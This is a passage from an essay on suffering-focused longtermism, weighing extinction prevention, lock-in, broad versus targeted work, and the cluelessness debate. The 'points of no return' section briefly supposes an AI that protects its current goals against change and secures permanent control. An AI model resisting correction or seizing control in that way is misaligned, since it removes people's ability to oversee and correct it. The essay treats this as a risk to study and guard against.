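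Rozendal concludes that deferring the choice has little option value. People good and capable enough to use the option would rarely need it, though there could be odd cases in which wise people had good reason to end the future and no other way to improve it.

### Why preventing extinction could still be good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless think that reducing extinction risk is good overall, for reasons that mostly don't depend on option value. One reason is that future people are much more likely to be indifferent to what we value than to want the exact opposite. An AI that wanted only paperclips wouldn't be particularly averse to happy lives, just as humans aren't particularly averse to paperclips. Altruistic people would use resources specifically to create good things, while few people would use them specifically to create bad ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the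 value in good futures to outweigh the disvalue in bad ones, except on fairly strongly downside-focused views.

They also consider that the universe might already contain a great deal of suffering, or something else bad, that a surviving civilisation could relieve. They guess there is a 20% chance of this, and that in that case altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving it. They guess altruists will have 40 times as many resources as people who want to do harm. On average, about 5% of the two groups' combined resources would then go towards relieving existing bad things and about 2.5% towards creating new ones. On these figures, even someone who cares only about preventing bad things should want humanity to survive.

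They call these wild guesses and say the two-to-one advantage is an upper bound, because there may not be that much suffering to relieve. A more serious problem for s-risks is that the calculation counts only deliberate harm. As they say elsewhere in the article, some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects of pursuing other goals. If side effects did as much harm as people do deliberately, the advantage would disappear.

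Their other main reason is that the same work prevents catastrophes that humanity would survive, which are much more likely than extinction. Such catastrophes could lead to wars and AI races, and could leave the survivors with crueller values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing them is worth about half as much as preventing extinction.

Rozendal agrees that this side effect could be decisive, but says that it depends on how often such disasters end in extinction. Suppose a pessimist values the future at −10 if there is no disaster, −12 if civilisation collapses and recovers, and 0 if everyone dies. If 5 in every 100 disasters kill everyone and the other 95 end in recovery, then for the pessimist, preventing all 100 does 50 units of harm and 190 of good. If 30 in 100 kill everyone, it does 300 units of harm and 140 of good. The break-even point is about 17 in 100. Rozendal assumes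 that recovery is likelier than extinction, because even a fairly small group living on fish, stored food or mushrooms could eventually rebuild, but that only puts the extinction rate below 50%, so it could still be well above or below 17%.

People who prioritise reducing suffering disagree about the result, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote several of them. Gloor tentatively thinks the benefits for stability and values don't make up for the greater chance of space settlement. Tomasik became less hopeful about reducing catastrophic risks because some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed rather likely to cause complete extinction if they caused a disaster at all. The philosopher David Pearce replies that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelty in the rest of nature.

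AI is a partial exception, because an AI that destroyed humanity would probably settle space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think reducing this risk is probably good even on the most sceptical view they consider.

None of this means people worried about s-risks should try to increase the risk of extinction. The forum post explicitly rejects that conclusion and recommends that some people work on making the future better if humanity survives.

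### Points of no return

Humanity could also lose this option without going extinct. Some things survivors might do are just as irreversible as extinction, so survival may be less cautious than the argument assumes. DiGiovanni gives two examples: settling space before people have reflected together, and permanently losing control to AI.

Space settlement removes the option of leaving the problem to wiser successors because of distance. Suppose settlers leave at half the speed of light, and 1,000 years later the people on Earth conclude that they should never have gone. A radio message would take another 1,000 years to reach the settlers, or another 99,000 years if they had left at 99% of the speed of light. By then they might have founded many colonies, and a message could not force them to stop. To do that, people on Earth would have to send something faster than the settlers' ships, or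 something powerful enough to defeat them when it arrived.

We can't leave the problem to wiser successors if an AI controls the future instead of them. An AI would have reason to protect its present goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would change his values. If it could defeat all its rivals, those goals might last as long as civilisation does. Millions of people might still be alive and debating ethics, but their conclusions would not affect what happened.

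People could lose the option this way without any AI rebelling, if a small group used AI to make its own rule permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that certain distributions of power, values or institutions may become effectively permanent within our lifetimes, and identifies the development of artificial general intelligence as a key moment when this could happen.

If lock-in could come soon, the speed of reflection matters a great deal. Suppose lock-in has a 5% chance of happening each decade and would remove the option completely. If people need 20 decades to reach the right conclusion, the chance that they can still act on it is about 36%, so an option that would otherwise be worth 2 is worth about 0.7. If they need 50 decades, the chance is about 8% and the option is worth about 0.15.

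Someone who takes option value seriously should therefore want to delay lock-in as well as prevent extinction. One commenter on the forum post fairly complained that its title might suggest that keeping options open doesn't work in general, when the post only criticises using option value to argue for preventing extinction. The reasons survival is a weak way to keep options open are also good reasons to postpone settlement and keep AI under human control. But there are exceptions because, as the post's author replied, a disappointing lock-in might prevent something worse. For example, a dull and slightly unjust world government that can't be overthrown would be better than a sadistic one.

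### Can wisdom make the option usable?

If survival alone preserves the option only weakly, making people wiser might do more. Take the case where successors would avert the bad future 2% of the time, and suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction before they get the opportunity. The option is then worth 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072. Removing the whole risk of extinction raises this to 0.08, while raising the successors' chance of acting from 2% to 4% doubles it to 0.144. (Preventing extinction has many other effects, but they aren't part of the option's value.)

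It matters a lot which part of wisdom improves. Suppose successors need good values, good judgement, unselfishness and coordination, and have an independent 60% chance of having enough of each. The chance that they have enough of all four is about 13%. If the chance of enough unselfishness is only 5%, the overall chance falls to about 1.1%, and even perfect judgement would raise it only to 1.8%. Better forecasting, the part of wisdom that researchers know best how to improve, may therefore do little to strengthen the case for leaving the problem to successors unless people also become less selfish.

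The wisdom also has to reach the people in power before lock-in. It helps little that most citizens have thought deeply about suffering if a few indifferent people control the most advanced AI. It also doesn't help if space settlers become wise a thousand years after leaving, because by then each colony can correct only itself.

This rescues the option value argument if we can expect wise people to be in charge at the right time, but Gloor's objection gives us reason to doubt that. Someone who says that humanity should survive *because* its successors will be wise has assumed the answer. It is less circular to say that people should first try to make those in power wiser, and that survival will then preserve a usable option. But that claim also needs evidence, and humanity has a mixed record of giving up profitable cruelty, from slavery to factory farming.

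The argument would also be circular if "wiser" meant "more likely to choose what we would want after ideal reflection". If it instead means having more of the four parts of wisdom, wiser successors could still decide to accept a trillion suffering programs for the sake of a magnificent civilisation.

Even if wisdom does what its supporters hope, most of the benefit may come from making bad futures less likely, rather than from the option to correct them. In the original example, bad futures had a 20% chance of happening and successors averted the harm 2% of the time, which left an expected harm of 3.92. Suppose greater wisdom cuts the chance of a bad future to 5% and raises the chance of averting its harm to 50%. The expected harm falls to 0.5. Making bad futures less likely would have reduced it to 0.98 on its own, while making successors better at averting harm would have reduced it only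 to 2. The option is worth 0.5 in the wiser world, a quarter of what it would be worth if people had become better at correcting bad futures but no better at avoiding them.

It makes sense to leave successors the questions that will still be open when they arrive, such as which programs can suffer and how much happiness makes up for suffering, because they will probably have better answers and we lose little by waiting. Leaving them the prevention of lock-in makes much less sense. They can't call back settlers who left centuries earlier or retake control from an AI that has already secured it, so an earlier generation has to make those decisions with whatever wisdom it has.

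## If we cannot foresee the effects, is broad wisdom a better bet than targeted work?

People who try to prevent lock-in today know very little about the future they want to improve. To work out what they could still do, Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. The altruist couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons, factory farms or AI, so he couldn't have made useful plans for dealing with them. But he might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit all sides would help. Tomasik concludes that these may still be among the best things to promote.

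His argument favours *broad* approaches, which improve general conditions such as institutions or norms, over *targeted* ones, which block a specific path to an s-risk. It requires less foresight than differential intellectual progress does, because nobody has to guess which technologies will be dangerous.

### Does success since 1800 tell us much?

DiGiovanni thinks we can learn only a little from a strategy's past success. His *Cluelessness* (2026), which summarises a series of essays he began in 2025, warns that whatever made a strategy work in the past could mislead us on a much larger and stranger scale. Peace and reflection helped people over the last two centuries because human welfare depended mostly on economic and social forces acting on human bodies, and those bodies hardly changed. In the far future, the welfare of all sentient beings may instead depend on how superintelligent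 AI settles space, or on bargains between minds that never meet.

Even the record since 1800 is open to dispute. Some dictators reflected on ambitious philosophical ideas and then tried to build utopias by force, and a stable civilisation gave factory farming time to spread. DiGiovanni says the trend of improvement no longer holds once we count farmed animals, a large new group of victims whose welfare depends on different forces. This is a concern for anyone applying the argument to s-risks, because the likely victims of an s-risk are also a new group. Nobody knows whether farmed animals would have fared better in a less peaceful and less thoughtful world, but not knowing what would have happened otherwise also makes it harder to credit peace and reflection with the gains to humans.

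The verdict also depends on the goal. Philosophical reflection did well at raising human welfare. But many people in 1800 cared more about saving immortal souls, and by that standard modern philosophy was a disaster. Helping all future beings is also a goal about welfare, but its stakes are more like those of saving souls, so it isn't obvious which case is the better guide.

### From single numbers to ranges

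DiGiovanni's wider argument is about *unawareness*, which means not having thought of some possible consequences at all, as distinct from being unsure how likely the known ones are. He also includes consequences that people can picture only vaguely. For example, "humans settle the galaxy" covers an enormous number of possible histories, from wonderful to horrifying.

He argues roughly as follows:

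1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone affected, you need some reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is vague enough, you have no such reason in either direction.
3. Everybody's understanding of the consequences across the cosmos is that vague, whichever two actions they compare.
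4. So impartial concern for everyone gives nobody a justified preference between any two actions.

He usually presents the second step as ranges. Suppose a programme to make governments wiser would prevent between 2 and 5 units of suffering by averting reckless decisions, and would cause between 0 and 5 units by making vast projects feasible. Compared with not running it, the programme would prevent a net total of between 2 − 5 = −3 and 5 − 0 = +5 units.

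DiGiovanni objects to acting on the midpoint, +1, because that treats the possibilities as evenly balanced around +1, and we have no evidence that they are. In his view, the evidence doesn't determine a single figure, so the range doesn't represent uncertainty about a true figure that more thought would reveal.

Comparing two strategies requires the range for the *difference* between them, which people can easily confuse with the range for each one. Suppose strategy A is worth 10 on one reasonable model of the future and −10 on another, while B is worth 9 and −11. Their ranges overlap almost completely, but A is better by 1 on both models, so anyone should prefer it. Under this rule, which philosophers call *maximality*, A counts as better than B only if it is better on every reasonable model. The wisdom programme fails this test because it does harm at one end of its range and good at the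 other.

If slight evidence in its favour, such as the experience since 1800, adds half a unit on every model, the range moves from [−3, +5] to [−2.5, +5.5]. That range still includes zero, so the choice remains unsettled. Half a unit would have been enough if the two options had been exactly equal, but here the evidence would have to add more than three units on the most pessimistic model. Similarly, when people can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer rarely settles the choice, which suggests that they never thought the two careers exactly equal.

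The ranges are wide partly because we have little evidence about what we've missed. People tend to think of possibilities that interest them, so the ones they know about are probably not a representative sample. Altruists have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether something helps, and DiGiovanni expects them to discover more.

Some people reply that unknown effects cancel out, since we have no idea whether they are good or bad. He answers that we do have some idea, but our reasons conflict. Discovering a new way for wisdom to backfire should change our guess about what else we have missed, and the change is unlikely to leave the good and bad effects perfectly balanced. The reply works for a coin toss, where the two sides are symmetrical, but it is much less plausible for the unknown effects of a wiser civilisation, because we have specific reasons for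 both hope and fear and no good way to weigh them.

### Why wisdom might not build the right capacity

*Capacity-building* means giving future people more knowledge, resources or influence instead of solving the problem now. It seems ideal when we can't foresee the effects of anything more specific. DiGiovanni divides it into two kinds, according to how much they disturb the world.

*High-footprint* capacity-building includes founding movements, spreading values, gaining influence over advanced AI and raising civilisational wisdom. People who favour it expect the future to go better if more of those in power share their goals, whatever else happens. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone knows how to bring this about. The power a set of values keeps in the far future depends on its supporters' access to advanced AI, their influence over governments and armies, how easily their ideas spread, their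 bargaining position and their ability to lock in what they want. Work that improves one of these might damage another. For example, helping the United States win an AI race might strengthen liberal democratic values but might also increase the danger that an AI escapes everyone's control.

He therefore objects that raising wisdom changes many things at once, and some of the side effects could matter more than the intended effect. This fits his claim that the value of the future doesn't rise steadily with wisdom. But listing ways a plan could backfire doesn't show that the harms are as large as the benefits. One reader commenting on *Cluelessness* took notes on the proposed dangers of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism, including *commitment races*, in which each party hurries to bind itself to its demands before the others do. The reader still doubted that these dangers could outweigh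 the intuitive benefits.

DiGiovanni's argument needs only some reasonable models on which greater wisdom does more harm than good, and others on which it does more good. That makes the argument hard to refute, but it also means the argument gives no reason to expect net harm. Someone convinced by it should be just as unwilling to campaign against wisdom as for it.

*Low-footprint* capacity-building includes saving money, getting to know a few influential people with similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. If you learn something and change little else, you will presumably make a better decision later. DiGiovanni agrees that this could happen, but asks whether it outweighs the possible harm. Money you save can't pay for something urgent now, and other people may copy you. If you spend your free time on s-risks instead of, say, virtue ethics, you will think of different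 plans later, and you may attempt a worse one than you otherwise would have.

He admits that these may look like nitpicks. They are certainly less worrying than the dangers of a worldwide campaign. It seems natural that a person who studies a problem for ten years will usually handle it better, and he gives no specific reason to expect the opposite. But if a few rare effects are enormous, they may outweigh the usual benefit.

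An older objection applies more clearly to money than to knowledge. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen asks why we should give more power to future decision-makers who might use it badly, since extra resources would make their mistakes larger. Suppose these decision-makers have 100 units of money, each of which prevents a unit of suffering if they choose well and causes one if they choose badly. If there is a 45% chance that they choose well, they prevent 45 units of suffering and cause 55 in expectation, a net increase of 10. Doubling their money doubles this increase to 20. Raising the chance that they choose well to 60%, with no extra money, instead reduces expected suffering by 20 units.

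So it matters whether capacity-building improves people's choices or only gives those choices larger effects. Teaching a government to assess whether software can suffer mostly improves its choices, whereas teaching it to complete huge projects on time mostly increases their effects.

Someone in a discussion with DiGiovanni argued that unawareness favours building capacity, because much of the value of capacity lies in being able to act on things nobody has thought of yet. This is a good point, and no other strategy has quite the same advantage. DiGiovanni asked for a more detailed argument, and replied that this advantage doesn't help if the side effects of building capacity still dominate. His reply is stronger against high-footprint capacity building, which has more side effects.

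### What critics said in 2026

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, invited people to attack the argument. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional solution or refutation, as well as smaller prizes. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) counted 76 essays. The judges awarded the smaller prizes but not the large one, and said their minds hadn't changed significantly. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this isn't independent confirmation that he is right.

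A reader of the announcement asked what is wrong with picking a single number if the only complaint is that it feels arbitrary. The reader argued that precise estimates work well in everyday decisions, and saw no difference in principle between the next year and the next million years. DiGiovanni replied that the number really is arbitrary, because people have no reason to choose it over nearby numbers. He thinks everyday estimates are imprecise too, but that the imprecision seldom affects the decision. If a medicine will help somewhere between 80 and 120 of the people who take it and harm nobody, a doctor doesn't need the exact figure.

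That answer also explains why he isn't sceptical about everything. He says we can trust our judgement when we understand the causes well and have often succeeded in similar cases. These conditions hold for a surgeon, but someone planning for other galaxies has no such understanding or record of success. Both conditions are matters of degree, though, so people can reasonably disagree about how well a 50-year plan to reform institutions meets them.

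*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. Saying we are clueless means that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated, which is a much stronger claim than saying we might be wrong. This seems a fair warning against giving up on research. DiGiovanni leaves some room for further research, since he presents his conclusion as a judgement about the arguments known so far and says he would like to be wrong.

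Another common response is to follow the plan that looked best anyway. If the argument is wrong, that plan is best, and if the argument is right, no other plan is better, so you lose nothing. DiGiovanni answers that this would work if the argument implied that all actions were *equally* good, but it implies that we can't compare them. If you give a 10% weight to a view on which the wisdom programme is worth exactly +1, and a 90% weight to a view on which its value ranges from −3 to +5, the combined value ranges from −2.6 to +4.6, which still includes zero.

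One commenter on *Cluelessness* objected that the calculation gives no reason to do anything else either. That is true of consequences, but people also have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion for those near them. DiGiovanni thinks these reasons still apply when nobody can compare the total consequences. They might favour something quite different from the original plan. The commenter's policy also doesn't show that making civilisation wiser reduces s-risks, and at most permits people to act as if it did.

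Some philosophers object that a person who can't compare certain options can make a series of trades that is sure to lose money. For example, someone might be unable to compare a painting with a violin, even when the painting comes with an extra $10. They might swap the painting and the $10 for the violin, and later swap the violin for the painting alone. Neither swap seems wrong to them, but they end up $10 poorer. DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes each choice should be judged without regard to earlier ones, a principle he finds less plausible than his own first premise. A sensible person could remember the first swap and refuse the second.

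#### Mixtures and degrees

The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, accepts most of the framework and tries to show that some preferences can still be justified. Suppose there are two reasonable models of the future. Option A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 on both. Tossing a fair coin to decide between A and B has an expected value of 5 on each model, which beats C's 4. We can therefore justify preferring the coin toss to C, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion.

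Thornley suggests ruling out options like C and choosing one that is uniquely best on some model. To find a candidate, you can ask what you would do if you had to name exact probabilities. One judge, quoted in *Results*, found the argument neat but the support thin, because an option that is best on one model may be terrible on another. For example, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one set of assumptions, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best on another. The method also can't choose between broad and targeted work if each is best on some reasonable model, which seems likely.

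Vinding, who shared second place, would replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one, so that small pieces of evidence count even when they don't settle the matter. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If the alternative is worth exactly zero, a wisdom programme with a range of [−3, +5] has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 4, so it scores 0.25. The slight extra evidence raises the midpoint to 1.5 and the score to about 0.38. A range entirely above zero would always score more than 1.

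But the result depends on where the range ends. If the worst reasonable estimate were −7 instead of −3, the midpoint would be −1 and the score would fall to about −0.17. One judge thought that the ends of real ranges are far too uncertain for such calculations. This is a serious problem because the most extreme models are usually the ones people have examined least. Still, it seems wrong to disregard a thousand models in favour because of one against, and using degrees at least avoids that. Vinding's essay recommends research to improve the estimates and building up flexible resources, both of which have a fairly small footprint.

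The other second-place essay defends *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In this version, you ask whether one option is better for each person affected, ignore the people for whom you can't tell, and choose based on the others. This may justify giving malaria nets to children today, but it offers little to somebody worried about s-risks. Unless we can say how an action affects a particular future victim, the method leaves out those they most want to protect.

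What people should do next therefore depends on which step of DiGiovanni's argument they reject. Those who accept bracketing have reason to help people and animals alive now. Those who think we should always form a best guess, even about the whole cosmos, ought to include as many strange considerations as they can, because leaving them out would make the guess worse. Those who accept most of the argument but make an exception for caution might save their resources until things are clearer. Only the last two groups still have a reason to compare ways of reducing s-risks.

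### Fewer side effects or fewer assumptions?

DiGiovanni is more hopeful in his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk than in his essays on unawareness. He suggests that people may avoid much of the difficulty by preventing a bad lock-in in the near future, or by preparing later generations to act on what they learn. Preventing a lock-in usually calls for targeted work and preparing later generations for broad work, though many projects fall in between.

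Targeted work changes a few things that people understand fairly well, so it is less likely to have unintended effects. Broad work depends less on any one account of how an s-risk would happen, so it might also help with dangers nobody has imagined. It is hard to combine these advantages.

As an invented example, suppose a targeted project helps only if four independent claims about the future are all true, and each is 70% likely. The chance that it helps is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%. A broad project that relies on only two such claims has a 49% chance of helping. But suppose also that the targeted project changes two features of society and the broad one changes ten, and that each change has an independent 10% chance of doing serious harm. The chance of at least one serious harm is then 19% for the targeted project and 65% for the broad one. The broad project looks better if such harms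 are easy to repair, but the targeted one looks better if they could be permanent.

These are the main kinds of work, most of which appear in the guide:

| Work | Kind | How it could help | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI designs that make conflict and near misses less likely | Targeted | Removes known causes of failed bargaining and reversed goals | The danger may come from something else |
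| Coordination and security at AI companies | Targeted | Slows races and keeps malevolent people from taking control | Companies outside the agreement may keep racing |
| Research on future civilisations, including aliens | Targeted | Shows whether settling space would add to suffering | A wrong model may encourage settlement |
| Stable institutions that favour compromise | Broad | Gives minorities more say on behalf of powerless beings | Stability may preserve bad values |
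| Concern for more kinds of beings | Broad | Gives more of them protection | People may create more of them, some miserable |
| Arguments against punishment for its own sake | Broad | Makes limitless revenge less acceptable | Opponents may campaign harder for it |

Research on decision theory can also be targeted. If powerful AI systems cooperated without contact, as in acausal trade, they might be less willing to cause suffering that others want to prevent. Some researchers also look for *safe Pareto improvements*, which are ways of handing a decision to an AI so that every party prefers the outcome to what would have happened otherwise. Both kinds of research are much narrower than teaching a civilisation to cooperate, and could be useless if future AI systems don't reason as the theories assume.

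Unawareness affects targeted work too, even when people know which outcome they want. DiGiovanni gives an example in which the future could belong to benevolent people, to a rogue AI or to malevolent rulers, in that order from best to worst. A project moves 10 percentage points of probability from the rogue AI to the benevolent people, but also moves 1 point from the rogue AI to the malevolent rulers. If the three futures have values *B*, *R* and *M*, the project changes expected value by

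0.10 × (*B* − *R*) − 0.01 × (*R* − *M*).

A project that succeeds ten times as often as it backfires still does net harm if the gap between the rogue AI and the malevolent rulers (*R* − *M*) is more than ten times the gap between the benevolent people and the rogue AI (*B* − *R*). If *B* − *R* is between 10 and 50 and *R* − *M* is between 50 and 500 (figures added here for illustration), the change is between −4 and +4.5, so the project is not clearly good. People with downside-focused views have most reason to worry about this, because they consider the worst future far worse than the others.

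The choice also depends on timing. According to the guide, improving institutions helps most if lock-in is unlikely to happen soon or nobody can prevent it directly. If a reform takes 30 years to have much effect and the chance of lock-in is 1% a year, the reform has about a 74% chance of taking effect before lock-in. At 5% a year, the chance is only 21%. Those who expect powerful AI to decide the future within a decade or two should therefore lean towards targeted work on AI, while those who expect the decisive event to be space settlement, centuries from now, have more time for broad work.

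### How neglected each approach is

Teachers, journalists, diplomats and reformers already promote parts of broad wisdom, and hardly any of them are thinking about s-risks. DiGiovanni's guide gives political polarisation as an example. Reducing it might reduce s-risks, but many people already work on it because they want better government, so one more person may add little.

Suppose 100,000 people work on better institutions and 50 on preventing AI systems from making terrible threats, and that each doubling of a field does the same amount of good. One extra person then enlarges the first field by 0.001% and the second by 2%. Better institutions would have to be 2,000 times as important, for reducing s-risks, to justify joining the larger field. (The numbers are invented, but the two fields surely differ greatly in size.)

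A field's neglect is a reason to join it only if the work is likely to help. An extra person in a tiny field also has more influence over its mistakes, such as publishing an idea that gives blackmailers new methods. A field may be small because others will solve the problem anyway. If every AI company has strong commercial reasons to fix some fault, people worried about s-risks don't need to spend their careers on it. Similarly, according to the guide, a smaller problem in AI deserves priority only if it is hard or obscure enough that others might leave it unsolved.

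This counts against promoting wisdom in general, but less against promoting the parts of it that most people ignore. For example, far more courses teach how to win negotiations than how to decide whether a simulated animal can suffer.

### Norms, warnings and a test for survival work

Some options are broader than a plan for a particular technology but narrower than making everyone wiser. One, which the guide calls potentially robust, is to promote a norm against actions that risk immense suffering. Such a norm could apply to simulated minds, wars in space and dangers that nobody has yet described. It would encourage restraint without giving people much more power to launch new ventures, so promoting it is less likely than raising general competence to leave civilisation partly competent.

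If one group promotes the norm by campaigning aggressively for its own view of suffering, others may campaign against it, and both efforts would be wasted. The guide instead recommends arguments and thought experiments that open-minded people would welcome even if they still disagreed about how much suffering matters. It also warns that some followers may conclude that they should reduce suffering by any means and act rashly on a crude theory. A norm against *risking* immense suffering partly guards against this, because it would also forbid reckless attempts to prevent suffering.

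The norm's weakness is that every large venture carries some risk of immense suffering, and so does doing nothing if animals are already suffering on other planets. People would therefore need to agree on how much risk is too much. A powerful group in a race might also accept the norm in public and ignore it in secret. Even so, a norm that stopped only the most obvious cases, such as threatening to torture simulated minds, would be worth having.

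Another option is to give knowledge to the people best placed to prevent an s-risk. They will know much more about the danger than we do, but may have much less time to prepare. An official who has a week to decide whether to license a vast simulation won't have time to develop a theory of which programs can suffer, but a careful guide to warning signs, written decades earlier, might help a good deal. DiGiovanni also recommends studying subjects that will probably be useful in many futures, including history, economics, game theory and machine learning, and promoting norms, such as cooperation, that are likely to keep work on s-risks going.

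This is still capacity-building, and a detailed account of how threats could cause suffering might reach someone who wants to make such threats. But the writers can limit who benefits by choosing what to publish and whom to tell. No one has that control when a whole civilisation becomes better at planning.

People could improve foresight in a similarly selective way. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where discoveries often overturn earlier conclusions, to see which methods hold up best as such discoveries become more frequent. A method that did well there would be better preparation for unfamiliar futures than one that had only predicted elections a year ahead. The objection to Tomasik's altruist would still apply, since even a field full of surprises is much more familiar than a civilisation spread across galaxies.

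Knutsson (2025) proposes that measures against extinction should not raise the risk of severe ill-being. This criterion can rule out some measures, though it doesn't identify the best one, and people who disagree about the value of a happy future could all accept it. For example, it might rule out a refuge that would preserve a cruel regime through a nuclear war but allow a treaty that made the war less likely.

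Taken literally, the test is very demanding, because a measure can fail it simply by making humanity more likely to survive. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, and surviving civilisations have a 1% chance of causing an s-risk. If extinction would rule out an s-risk, the overall chance of one rises from 0.90% to 0.92%. To pass, the measure would also have to cut the risk among survivors from 1% to about 0.978%. Work that prevents wars or calms an AI race might well achieve this small reduction, but a shelter that only keeps people alive would not.

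The criterion can't avoid DiGiovanni's problem, because nobody can prove that a measure won't increase severe suffering in some unforeseen way. If it required proof, it would forbid nearly everything. A more practical version would require people to look hard for ways the measure could increase severe suffering, and to change or drop it if they found a likely one. This would stop people from using the option value of survival as an excuse to ignore what survivors might do, but it would still rely on the kind of best guess that DiGiovanni distrusts.
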